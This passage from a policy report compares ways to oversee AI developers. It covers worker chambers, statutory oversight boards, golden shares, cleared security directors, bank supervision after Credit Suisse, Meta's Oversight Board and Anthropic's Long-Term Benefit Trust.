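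She also quotes an open letter from AI workers that weakens her case. Its signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking out, which supports her view of whistleblowing, but they also did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. A workers' chamber is arguably a bespoke structure, though a much stronger one than they probably had in mind.

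Two chambers with equal rights can deadlock. If the workers refuse a release, the model is not released, which is the cautious result. But if the chambers cannot agree on a new chief executive, the old one may stay on, and Ferreras's essay gives no way to break the tie. A company could require both chambers' consent for a release but let either chamber suspend a chief executive.

### A separate oversight board

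*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Carter, 2026), a note in the Brooklyn Law Review, borrows the German separation of the two boards. It proposes that Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, create a new legal form called the Artificial Intelligence Corporation. These companies would have a management board and a technical oversight board, each with clearly defined powers. The law would also set mandatory "development gates", or checkpoints, for AI systems. Carter argues that these duties should come from statute because voluntary arrangements such as Anthropic's cannot withstand the commercial pressure of AI development.

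A statute would stop a company from abolishing its oversight board when the board became inconvenient. Separating that board from the management board would also keep overseers from judging plans they had helped to make. But a two-board structure doesn't determine who sits on the oversight board. In Germany, separate laws set how many supervisory seats workers get, and small stock corporations founded since the 1994 reform use the same structure with no worker seats. If investors elected every member of a technical oversight board, its members might be highly qualified and still owe their positions to the people they were supposed to restrain.

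Requiring "technical" members is also a choice. Engineers can judge whether a test was sound, but whether a remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on who would bear it. Tumilty and colleagues report that scientists on ethics boards sometimes dominate discussion at the expense of other members, and a board made up entirely of specialists would exclude those other members altogether.

### A veto body with several constituencies

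*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for who should choose each member. It concerns the military use of university research, so an AI company would have to adapt the design. It proposes a body of eight to ten members that can block the transfer or deployment of research, but not the research itself or its publication. The research community would elect two or three scientists, and affected communities would appoint two or three of their own representatives. The law faculty would appoint one lawyer, and the ethics and policy faculty would appoint one or two experts. Professional organisations could add one or two more members. All members would have an equal vote.

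The university's leaders would choose none of them, which removes the main weakness of the ethics boards. But the dispute would move to an earlier stage, when somebody must decide which communities count as affected and which organisations may speak for them. The affected communities may be fairly clear for a system that helps select military targets, but a general-purpose model could affect almost anyone, and whoever drew up the list of organisations would have much of the power that the design takes from management.

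Sahoo and colleagues take tokenism seriously and offer practical remedies:

- Community members would receive $50–100 an hour, or $5,000–10,000 a year, so that people who cannot afford unpaid work could serve.
- The institution would pay for training, travel, interpreters and independent lawyers.
- Members would serve terms of two to three years, with at most two terms in a row.

Giving each group more than one representative should also help, because a lone outsider has no ally, and two or three can reflect disagreement within a community. For an AI developer, the most useful addition might be paid technical staff who answer to the outside members, since $10,000 a year does not buy enough time to check a frontier model's test results. The money should also come from a fund that the company cannot cut.

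These remedies follow sensibly from the complaints of ethics board members, but Sahoo and colleagues report no trial of them. They support the veto itself with comparisons to other fields and a toy model. In the model, responsibility for preventing misuse is spread over n actors, and the share that anyone can enforce is:

Enforceable share = α^(n−1) ÷ n

Here α is the chance that each further actor cooperates. With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, the share is about 13%. With a veto, the model sets the share to 100%. In a second part of the model, each institution chooses how much to restrain itself, and it gains more by abandoning restraint when its rivals show it. The default values give a restraint of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a veto, restraint equals the level the veto enforces. The model therefore assumes that the veto works, so it is not evidence that a real one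 would.

The sample rules also give affected communities less power than Sahoo and colleagues say they should have, which is to lead and control such bodies. Their example of a university committee has three researchers, two ethics or policy experts, two community representatives and one lawyer, and a veto needs five of the eight votes. The two community representatives would have to persuade three other members, and any four members could prevent a veto.

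| Arrangement | Whom the seats are for | Who chooses the holders | What the holders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research ethics boards | Non-scientists and people without ties to the institution | The rules do not say | Cast at least one vote on a board of five or more |
| German companies with over 2,000 employees | Workers | Workers | Cast half the votes, but the chair breaks ties |
| German coal and steel companies | Workers, plus a neutral member | Workers; both sides nominate the neutral member | Cast half the votes, with the neutral member deciding ties |
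| Indian village councils | Women | All voters | Lead the council |
| Ferreras's second chamber | Workers | Workers | Veto the main strategic decisions |
| Sahoo and colleagues' sample committee | Researchers, affected communities, ethics and legal experts | Mostly the groups themselves | Block a use with five of eight votes |

Deadlock in this design favours the developer. When a university accepts a military grant, the grant goes ahead unless the committee decides otherwise within 30 days. This deadline addresses the complaint that outside members would hold up research indefinitely. But at an AI company, management could get a model released by sending the evidence late, and a release could also go through because a few members were absent or undecided. If the model could not be released until the committee reached a decision, the company would have a reason to give members the evidence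 they need promptly.

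## How do outside vetoes and overrides work in other industries?

Governments can already veto or override some decisions of private companies in steel, defence and banking. Golden shares let a government block specified decisions. American rules on foreign ownership put government-approved directors on the boards of defence contractors. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change course and can ultimately take away its licence.

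### Golden shares

A golden share carries a veto over listed decisions, whatever its economic value. Margaret Thatcher's government used golden shares widely in the 1980s to stop unwelcome buyers from taking over state companies, such as Jaguar, Britoil and Rolls-Royce, immediately after it sold them. The companies' articles of association listed acts, such as letting one shareholder own more than 15% of Jaguar, that were invalid without the written consent of the government minister who held the share.

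The veto depended on the minister's willingness to use it. In 1988 the government let BP buy Britoil after BP gave assurances about how it would run the company. In 1989 the government gave up its share in Jaguar more than a year before it was due to expire, and Ford bought the carmaker. The British shares gave the government a place in the negotiations but did not keep either company independent.

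The European Court of Justice began to limit golden shares in 2002. It treated them as restrictions on the free movement of capital, because a government veto can deter investors from other member states. A government could keep one only if it served a public interest and went no further than necessary. The court rejected France's veto over large shareholdings in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because investors could not tell why the minister might refuse. On the same day it upheld Belgium's powers over two gas companies. The Belgian minister could oppose only certain decisions, on grounds of energy supply and within strict time limits, and had to give reasons that a court could review. In 2003 it ruled against Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA.

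Volkswagen combined reserved seats with a blocking minority. In German companies, major decisions normally need 75% of the votes cast, so a shareholder needs more than 25% to block one. A 1960 law raised Volkswagen's threshold to more than 80%, which let the state of Lower Saxony block major decisions with about 20%. The law also capped each shareholder at 20% of the votes and let the federal government and Lower Saxony each appoint two members of the supervisory board.

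In 2007 the court ruled against all three provisions, because together they gave public authorities more influence than their investment would normally bring. Germany then repealed the voting cap and the statutory right to appoint directors but kept the 80% threshold. The European Commission sued again and lost in 2013. Lower Saxony can therefore still block major decisions, and it appoints two directors under the company's own articles of association.

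Lower Saxony's veto came from the voting threshold rather than its two board seats. The seats also did not guarantee that the state knew what the company was doing. Its premier and economics minister were both on the board in 2015, when American regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests.

### The US Steel share

The United States had rarely used golden shares before June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel. President Trump allowed the purchase under a national security agreement that gave the government one Class G share. David Plotinsky, a former acting head of the Justice Department's foreign investment section, told S&P Global that it was "not normal" for the government to get shares in companies it reviews. The share pays nothing and the government cannot sell it, according to a memo by the law firm Cravath.

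The company needs the consent of the president or his designee before it can do any of the following:

- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name or reincorporate abroad
- reduce or delay $14 billion of promised investment
- transfer production or jobs out of the United States
- close or idle plants before agreed dates, apart from ordinary temporary stoppages
- buy competing American businesses, or take certain decisions on trade, labour and foreign sourcing

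Holland and Alper reported the conditions on investment, jobs and plants from a social media post by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Fortune (2025) noted that the companies published a similar list but not the agreement itself. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell how the company could challenge a refusal.

The companies also said that the government would appoint an "independent" director. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) chose David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer who may be independent of Nippon Steel but is not independent of the government. Trump gave the consent powers to William Kimmitt, an under secretary in the same department. Both men hold these roles only while they are government employees, unless the president decides otherwise.

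The powers are also unusually personal. PublicSource found in securities filings that Trump or his designee holds them while he is president, and that the Treasury and Commerce departments hold them under any other president.

The best-known use came within three months. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the roughly 800 workers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick called the chief executive and told him Trump would block the plan, and the company dropped it. Because the threat was enough, counting only formal refusals would understate the share's power. But this plan was easy to block, since the company had announced it and anyone could see whether the plant was still running.

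### China's one-percent stakes

Chinese state bodies have taken stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of several technology companies, including ByteDance, Weibo and Alibaba. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The subsidiary held licences for ByteDance's video and news services in China.

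The board seat and 1% stake carry little voting power, so they probably matter more as a source of information and a reminder of who backs the director. One owner of the ByteDance investor had links to China's internet regulator, which has far more power over online platforms than any minority shareholder. Outsiders rarely learn how these directors vote, so it is hard to separate the board seat's effect from the regulator's. An independent trust with the same seat but no regulator backing it would probably have much less influence.

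### Security directors in defence companies

The United States lets foreigners own companies that do secret government work, but it limits what the owners can see and control. The rules, set out in the federal code of regulations (eCFR, *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*), apply when a foreign interest could direct a company's affairs in a way that exposes classified information or harms classified contracts, even if it has not used that power.

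A company that comes under foreign influence cannot get access to classified information until it agrees on protective measures with the responsible security agency, often the Defense Department. If the company already has access, the agency may let it continue while they negotiate, provided nothing suggests the information is at risk. If the company stops negotiating in good faith, the agency moves to end its access.

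The measures become stricter as the owner's power grows:

| Owner's position | Usual measure | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director | A board resolution that shuts the owner out of classified matters | Its shares |
| A right to a board seat, but no control | A security control agreement, with at least one outside director | Its seat |
| Control | A special security agreement, with outside directors | A direct voice in the business, but no board majority |
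| Control, with stronger separation | A proxy agreement or voting trust, which gives the owner's votes to approved American citizens | Its economic interest |

The outside directors must be American citizens who live in the United States, hold security clearances and have no earlier connection with the company or its owner. The agency can object if they sit on too many other boards. Together with executives and directors who hold clearances, they form what the U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments* calls a Government Security Committee. The committee writes the rules for protecting classified information and checks that the company follows them. The company's security officer advises the committee and attends its meetings.

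These directors can keep classified information from the owner, even one that holds every share. Under a special security agreement, the owner's directors can discuss sales, budgets and strategy but have no right to see the classified work. A proxy agreement goes further, because the proxy holders run the company independently. Under the Defense Department's version, the owner may keep a say over a few fundamental matters, such as a merger, the sale of most of the company's assets or a bankruptcy filing.

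The government agency also meets directly with the committee at least once a year and reviews a compliance report from the company. *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (Brower and Capito, 2025) advises companies to plan carefully because it is hard to remove a troublesome outside director, who may complain to the government about improper control. The difficulty of removal protects a director who objects, but it could also protect one who is merely hard to work with.

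For the most sensitive categories of information, a company under a special security agreement may need the consent of a second body, such as the National Security Agency. That body must answer within 30 days or, if it needs more information, say so by then and report progress every 30 days. The deadline puts pressure on officials to respond, but the company gets no access to that category until they consent. Under the 30-day limit that Sahoo and colleagues propose for university committees, by contrast, silence counts as permission. A company can dispute a finding of foreign influence through the government's appeal channels, but it gets no new access in the meantime.

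The government's leverage comes from being a customer, so a company that wants no classified work can ignore the system. Little is publicly known about how often the directors have stopped a leak or overruled an owner, because the work is secret and successful protection leaves little evidence.

### Bank supervision

Bank supervisors have the widest range of powers of the three. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two of the main American supervisors, have long kept examiners inside the largest banks. The Comptroller's office is funded by fees it levies on banks, while the Federal Reserve relies mostly on its own income. A bank therefore cannot punish its examiners by cancelling their contract.

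Supervision in the United States usually escalates as follows:

1. Examiners write to the bank about a problem and set a date for fixing it.
2. The supervisor asks the board to sign an agreement to put the problem right.
3. It issues a public order, which can restrict the bank's growth or require more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.
4. It fines the bank, or removes managers and bars them from the industry.
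5. The authorities end the bank's deposit insurance or close it.

A bank can contest a formal order before an administrative judge and then in a federal court. In an emergency, a supervisor can issue a temporary order that takes effect at once, and the bank has ten days to ask a court to suspend it.

Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks supervised each other through their clearing house, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out. The clearing house examined members when rumours spread, published its findings, and suspended or expelled offenders. Expulsion was a serious threat because banks needed the clearing house to settle payments. The paper uses this history to argue that supervision of AI laboratories could also begin by contract rather than statute.

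### Credit Suisse

The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had strong powers over Credit Suisse but could not prevent its collapse in March 2023. FINMA (2023) reported that since 2012 it had opened 43 preliminary investigations of the bank, issued nine reprimands and filed 16 criminal charges. It completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews and found 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high-risk or critical.

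Some of FINMA's interventions at Credit Suisse were severe. According to its *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), the regulator demanded extra capital, restricted parts of the bank's business and intervened in how it was run. After two large scandals in 2021, FINMA wrote to the bank's chair to say it doubted that the managers could handle a difficult situation. By the end of 2022, 11 of the 13 members of the executive board were new, but the bank's problems continued.

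FINMA concluded that it had exhausted its legal powers. It could not impose fines, could publicise its proceedings only in exceptional cases, and could challenge the bank's strategy only by showing that it created risks the bank had not adequately covered. Any shortcomings in a manager's conduct would show only after FINMA had approved the appointment. FINMA (2024) added that foreign supervisors had some of the powers it lacked.

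The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) only partly accepted this account. It blamed the bank's own leaders for the collapse and agreed that FINMA had made ample use of its tools. But it found that FINMA very rarely turned its expectations into formal rulings and had to repeat some requests for years. A bank has to obey a formal ruling or contest it in court, whereas it can treat a letter as open to discussion.

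The inquiry's most damaging finding concerned FINMA's 2017 agreement to disregard the effect of a coming accounting change on the capital of Credit Suisse's main operating company. FINMA expected this concession to add about 8 billion Swiss francs to the company's reported capital, but it added 15.3 billion when the bank first applied it at the end of 2019. Without it, the company's capital ratio, which compares capital with the riskiness of a bank's assets, would have fallen from 10% at the end of 2019 to 5% by the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum. The committee concluded that the concession was lawful but inappropriate, and that it hid the bank's true position when raising money might have been easier. The concession also kept the reported ratio above the legal minimum, and a breach would have given FINMA grounds for tougher action.

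Another weakness was the regulator's access to information. FINMA repeatedly reprimanded Credit Suisse between 2014 and 2019 for reporting to it inadequately. It devoted the equivalent of about 58 full-time staff to Credit Suisse and UBS together, while Credit Suisse alone had about 50,000 employees. It relied on regular meetings, about 20 inspections a year at each bank, and outside auditors, rather than on resident examiners. Credit Suisse chose and paid its main regulatory auditor, subject to FINMA's approval.

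Politics also played a part. The committee found that after 2015 the Swiss government made concessions to the large banks to keep them competitive, despite objections from FINMA and the central bank. Political pressure on FINMA grew, relations between its chair and the finance minister worsened, and the chair resigned at the end of 2020.

FINMA prepared to use its strongest power. Customers withdrew more than 100 billion francs after rumours spread in October 2022, and FINMA began drafting a restructuring order that month. The order would have wiped out the shareholders' equity, raised the group's capital by about 73 billion francs, replaced the chair and temporarily suspended shareholders' rights. It was ready to sign on 19 March 2023, but the authorities arranged for UBS to buy the bank with state support instead.

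FINMA's reasons for leaving the order unsigned show why a supervisor may avoid its strongest power. Nobody had restructured a bank of this size and international reach in this way, and investors were already nervous. The order would not have provided the cash the bank needed. FINMA could still turn to restructuring if a merger failed, but a failed restructuring would leave only bankruptcy. Rosenbacke and colleagues take the case as a reminder that a supervisor must use its powers as well as hold them. That is fair for the years before 2022, when FINMA could have issued more formal rulings, but less convincing for the final weekend, when a merger was the less dangerous option.

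Swiss law has been slow to respond. In April, FINMA (2026) was still asking for the power to impose fines and intervene early. In August, the government opened a consultation on both powers, penalties for delay, and a general duty to publicise completed proceedings (Federal Council, *Too-big-to-fail regulations*, 2026). The consultation runs until 19 November, and parliament must still pass the law. According to WealthBriefingAsia, the Swiss Bankers Association has warned that FINMA could become a "super-authority".

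### The three mechanisms compared

| | Golden share | Security directors | Bank supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company proposes a listed decision | A foreign interest could influence classified work | The bank breaks a rule or takes risks it cannot cover |
| Holder | A minister or president | Approved outside directors, backed by a security agency | A public supervisor |
| Speed | Immediate, because the company needs consent first | New access waits for approval | Often years for letters and proceedings; days in a crisis |
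| Appeal | Courts in the European Union; unclear for US Steel | Government appeal channels | Courts |
| Record of use | Britain let BP and Ford buy; US Steel dropped a plan after a threat | Little public evidence | FINMA completed 14 proceedings but never signed its restructuring order |

### What would carry over to AI

A list of decisions that need outside consent would be easy to copy. An AI developer's charter could require consent before it releases a model above a stated level of capability or hands a model's weights to another company. The US Steel agreement also protects promised spending, and a charter could likewise bar cuts to the safety budget without consent. But the holder of the veto would need a clear purpose. The president's veto at US Steel covers jobs and plants, which politicians have their own reasons to protect. A government with a similar share in an AI developer might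 use it to get the models it wanted sooner.

The defence rules offer a way to give overseers sensitive information without passing it to investors. Outside directors with security clearances could read test results on dangerous capabilities, while directors chosen by shareholders would see only what they needed to run the business. This would also reduce the risk of leaks from having worker or public representatives on an ordinary board. But the arrangement needs a sanction as strong as the loss of classified contracts. A government could buy AI only from developers that set up a committee of these cleared directors, though a developer with enough private customers could refuse.

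The bank supervisors' system of escalating steps would work for AI developers if each step had a deadline. For example, a developer that ignored a letter for 60 days could automatically face a formal order. A fixed rule would have helped at Credit Suisse, where supervisors made the same requests year after year. The law would also have to specify whether an order stays in force during an appeal, because halting an AI release would achieve little if the developer could release the model while a court considered the case. FINMA wants Switzerland to consider making capital orders effective immediately, even when a bank appeals.

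AI has no equivalent of the capital ratio. Banks and supervisors argue over how to calculate it, but they agree on what it measures and on a legal minimum. Developers and governments have not agreed on how dangerous a model may be before someone must stop it, so an AI supervisor would have to defend both its test and its threshold every time. Even good measures would not be enough, since Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements and still came close to insolvency when customers lost confidence in it. An AI supervisor would therefore need some power to act on its own judgement, giving reasons that a court could review, as in the Belgian gas cases.

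Bank supervisors also have ways to limit the damage when they intervene. A central bank can lend, another bank can take over the customers, and deposit insurance protects most savers. No similar arrangements exist for a major AI developer, so an order to shut one down could disrupt every business that relies on its models. Blocking a single release is much milder, since the company can keep selling its older models. An AI overseer might therefore find its veto easier to use than FINMA found its restructuring order.

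## What happened to the outside boards that technology companies set up?

The outside boards at technology companies get their powers from the companies, unlike bank supervisors, who get theirs from statutes. The companies decide what a board may rule on and how long to fund it. Meta's Oversight Board has been taking cases since 2020. Google closed its AI ethics council about a week after announcing it, most of Axon's ethics board resigned after three years, and DeepMind negotiated for legal independence from Google but never got it.

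### How Meta built its Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Oversight Board in 2018. The company was facing criticism for letting outsiders obtain the personal data of millions of users in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and for failing to deal with hate speech during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg compared the planned board to a supreme court. AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019) reported that the board's charter let it overrule even him on whether a post belonged on the platform.

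Meta funds the Oversight Board through a separate trust. It announced $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million later. The board says these contributions are irrevocable and can only fund its work. Meta therefore cannot punish a ruling by taking money back, but nothing obliges it to contribute more when the money runs out.

Under the Oversight Board's charter, Facebook chose the first co-chairs, then chose the other founding members with them. A committee of members now selects candidates, and the trustees formally appoint them. The board had 21 members in late 2025, all on fixed terms, according to its five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues point out in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* that the company cannot dismiss members for decisions it dislikes. Meta's influence over who serves should therefore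 fade as the founding members leave.

### Binding on posts, advisory on policy

A user who disagrees with Meta's decision about a post must appeal to Meta first and can then appeal to the Oversight Board. Meta can also refer cases itself. The board chooses its cases, questions Meta, invites public comments and publishes a ruling with its reasons, which Meta must carry out. This is an override because Meta has already decided the matter. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists three kinds of binding decision: a full review, a shorter analysis for cases where Meta changes its mind after the board selects them, and a rapid review for emergencies, which takes up to 30 days.

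The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta has to reply publicly within 60 days but is free to refuse.

The Oversight Board's binding power covers very little of what happens on Meta's platforms. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hate speech rules. The board published a little over 200 decisions in its first five years. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair, told Platformer in *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* that it had "always been a little bit of a fiction" that individual decisions are very meaningful in themselves. He thinks a case matters when the board uses it to press for a wider change.

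Some of those wider changes were substantial. After the board ruled that Iranian protesters could post a slogan meaning "down with Khamenei", Meta allowed it generally during the protests, and Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same accounts. The board also made 32 recommendations after investigating "cross-check", a programme that gave high-profile users extra reviews before Meta removed their posts. These reviews had left posts that broke the rules up for days, while they spread fastest. Meta later reported that it was resolving 90% of the reviews in the cross-check queues 96% faster than six months before. The board's recommendations have probably changed more than its binding rulings, although they work only when Meta agrees.

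### Who counts the recommendations

By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 recommendations, according to Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, which Meta publishes. There are two success rates, and they measure different things:

- The Oversight Board says that Meta has implemented 75% of its recommendations. Two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, explain that this includes recommendations that Meta adopted only in part.
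- Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives 80%, but this is the share that the company has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing".

The board's figure is the better guide because it counts what Meta did rather than what Meta agreed to consider. The board's data team asks Meta for proof and publishes its assessments. But both organisations look better when the number is high, and neither percentage distinguishes a small change from a large one. Meta started telling users which rule their post had broken, but it did not publish the data it uses to check how accurately it enforces its rule on violence and incitement. Outsiders could have used that data to look for errors.

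### The January 2025 changes

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts. It also loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Meta could have asked the Oversight Board for an advisory opinion first, as it has on other policies, but the announcement took the board by surprise, according to Platformer.

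The Oversight Board's first statement welcomed Meta's change to fact-checking. The board then added an update saying it would review further changes that Meta had announced. The next day, its co-chair Helle Thorning-Schmidt told the BBC that she was "very concerned", particularly about the effect on minorities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board frustrated with decision to kill moderation* (2025).

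The board had no power to suspend the new rules. In April it published its first rulings to address them, in 11 cases that users had appealed (the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*). It let Meta leave up posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms, and ordered it to remove others containing racist slurs. It also criticized Meta for acting "hastily" and for not saying whether it had first checked the effect on human rights. BusinessWorld's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* adds that the board urged Meta to assess the possible harm. In its statement, Meta welcomed the rulings that left posts up or restored them but did not address the removals, according to InnovationAus.

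Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argued that, judging by the rulings, the board seemed to be growing more tolerant of harmful or discriminatory speech. A board afraid of losing its funder might rule this way, but a single batch of cases is weak evidence, especially since it also included a public rebuke.

Meta did consult the board later in 2025, on extending Community Notes to other countries. Meta says it asked which factors to consider in the rollout, a narrower question than whether to go ahead with it. In September 2026 Meta began testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there. The board urged Meta not to replace them, but its advice was not binding. A company that can rewrite its rules can comply with every ruling on individual posts and still decide what kind of speech its platforms allow.

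### Money and AI in 2026

In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, from unnamed sources, that Meta had told members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's 2026 funding, planned further cuts, and was referring fewer cases. A month later it agreed to additional funding that secures the board's operations through 2028. Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced the agreement and said that Meta had also renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* gave the amount as $13 million. In 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years, so the new money is less than half of one year's funding at that rate.

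Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the board since its creation, told Platformer that the short funding cycles make members less willing to push back, because many want to keep their well-paid positions. The board also hoped to provide similar oversight to other platforms, but none has accepted it.

Meta's Oversight Board has a better record than its troubles suggest. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, credits it with meaningful independence from Meta and real reforms. Klonick reluctantly graded it a C, but said that before it existed, governments and campaign groups had no regular way to be heard by the company.

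AI takes up a growing part of the Oversight Board's work. In September 2026 the board ordered Meta to remove two deepfake videos, one of a Scottish councillor and one of a Muslim health campaigner. It called Meta's policies on AI-generated content "consistently and fundamentally inadequate". Meta said it would comply within seven days (The Standard, *Oversight Board blasts 'inadequate' Meta safeguards for AI deepfakes*, 2026), but it has not agreed to many of the board's recommendations on labelling AI content (Bell, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, 2026).

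In October the Oversight Board announced research on how platforms should use language models to moderate posts (Oversight Board, 2026, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*). Later that month it criticised Meta for removing posts linked to the American "No Kings" protests and a Brazilian election. Meta blamed the removals on technical faults (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*).

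The board's binding power covers posts and, in a pilot that began in 2026, user accounts. It can order Meta to take down a deepfake but not to change a model that makes deepfakes. It was also slow to comment on Meta's own AI products. Platformer points out that the board said nothing after revelations in 2025 that Meta's policies had let its chatbots engage in "sensual" roleplay with children. Carozza agreed that the board had room to speak more generally, and thought the comparison with a court had held it back.

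### Google, Axon and DeepMind

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. The council could advise Google on the ethics of its AI work but could not block anything. Thousands of employees, who had no formal say over the council, signed a petition against one member, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google had picked all the members, so objections to one of them quickly became objections to the whole project. Google closed the council after the protest, before it had reviewed any products.

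The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, could also only give advice. The company sometimes followed that advice, as in 2019, when it agreed not to put face recognition on its body cameras.

In 2022 a majority of Axon's ethics board advised against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools, without putting the plan to the board. Schuett and colleagues recount that nine of the eleven members resigned, which effectively ended the board. Axon suspended the project within days. The resignations had more effect than the board's advice, but members could resign only once. Axon's next ethics council gives feedback on a limited number of products.

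DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, wanted a more durable arrangement. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, possibly one like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks without an agreement. DeepMind's leaders told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the laboratory's work instead.

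By the time DeepMind was bargaining, Google already owned it and paid for its research, so its founders had much less leverage than before the sale.

An internal committee can have some influence without legal independence. Schuett and colleagues report that DeepMind's review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

### Would the Meta model work for AI?

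Yoshino and Lemos think AI companies should copy much of the Oversight Board's design. As members, they have an interest in its reputation, though they admit that it is "far from perfect". They ask for three things:

- **Independent overseers.** The body should make some binding decisions, control its own membership and draw members from around the world. Its funding should be irrevocable, and members should serve fixed, staggered terms.
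- **Outside standards.** It should judge the company by rules that the company cannot change for convenience, such as international human rights law or commitments made in advance.
- **Published reasons.** It should explain its decisions in public, and the company should have to respond to both rulings and advice.

When Meta rewrote its rules in January 2025, the Oversight Board would have had little basis for criticising the decision if it could only apply Meta's own rules. Human rights law provided that basis, but it did not give the Board the power to keep the old rules in force. An AI company that wanted its commitments to hold would need to give its oversight body a veto over weakening them, as well as outside standards to apply.

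Human rights law would help with some disputes about AI, such as those over censorship or discrimination by a chatbot. It offers much less guidance on when a company should withhold a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would have to set that risk threshold in advance, perhaps with a regulator.

An AI oversight body would also find it harder to publish its reasons. Readers of an Oversight Board ruling can usually understand the disputed post well enough to judge the decision themselves, but an AI oversight body would have to keep dangerous details of a model secret, so outsiders would have to take part of its judgement on trust.

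The hardest thing to copy is the timing of the board's review, which comes after Meta's decision. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, although the post may be of little use after an election has passed, but a post it wrongly leaves up can do permanent damage. In one case, three moderators left up a video that revealed the identities of men in Nigeria who had been beaten for allegedly being gay. The board ordered the video removed, but viewers had already seen the men's faces.

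A dangerous AI model raises the same problem on a larger scale. The Oversight Board sometimes takes most of a year to decide a case, and even its 30-day emergency procedure would be far too slow if someone had already used the model in an attack or copied its weights. An AI body would need to rule before release instead of waiting for an injured user to appeal, and the company would have to submit every model above an agreed level of capability. If the body wrongly blocked a model, the company could still release it later, though customers would lose the benefits in the meantime.

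Developers can make some release decisions easier to reverse. Schuett and colleagues describe staged release, in which a company publishes a smaller model first and a larger one only if it sees no serious misuse, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. A company can also keep the model on its own servers, check who its customers are and cut off access. An appeals board like Meta's would be useful for the resulting disputes over suspended accounts or requests a chatbot refuses, because the company can correct mistakes in these cases.

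## Who has the final say at Anthropic?

Nobody has the final say on everything at Anthropic. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust controls some board seats and the founders control others. Since the company listed its shares in November 2026, filling the seat that could decide a split between them appears to require the agreement of both. The Trust helps choose directors but does not rule on individual decisions, as Meta's Oversight Board does. That board has no role in choosing who runs Meta.

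### The 2023 design

The Trust got its powers in 2023, when Anthropic completed its Series C funding round and amended its charter to create a special class of shares, Class T, for the Trust alone. These shares let the Trust elect and remove some of the directors. The number would grow in stages as time passed and the company raised more money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. The trustees would have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they could weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders'. Investors also got a new board seat, for a director elected by the Series C investors and later ones.

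The phased start gave Anthropic time to see how the trustees behaved before the trustees chose most of the board. It also kept the Trust in the minority during the company's early years.

Under the Trust's design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the Trust gained seats. Anthropic presented the Trust as an experiment, and the override was its way of correcting the experiment if it went wrong. Because trustees choose their own successors, nobody could otherwise have dealt with trustees who became incompetent or lost interest in the Trust's purpose. But the stockholders voting would include the investors whom the Trust was supposed to restrain.

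AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, objected mainly that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the Trust. It argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. How serious this was depended on the share of votes needed to amend the Trust. If two-thirds were enough, stockholders with more than a third of the votes could block a change. If the threshold were 90%, those with just over a tenth could block it.

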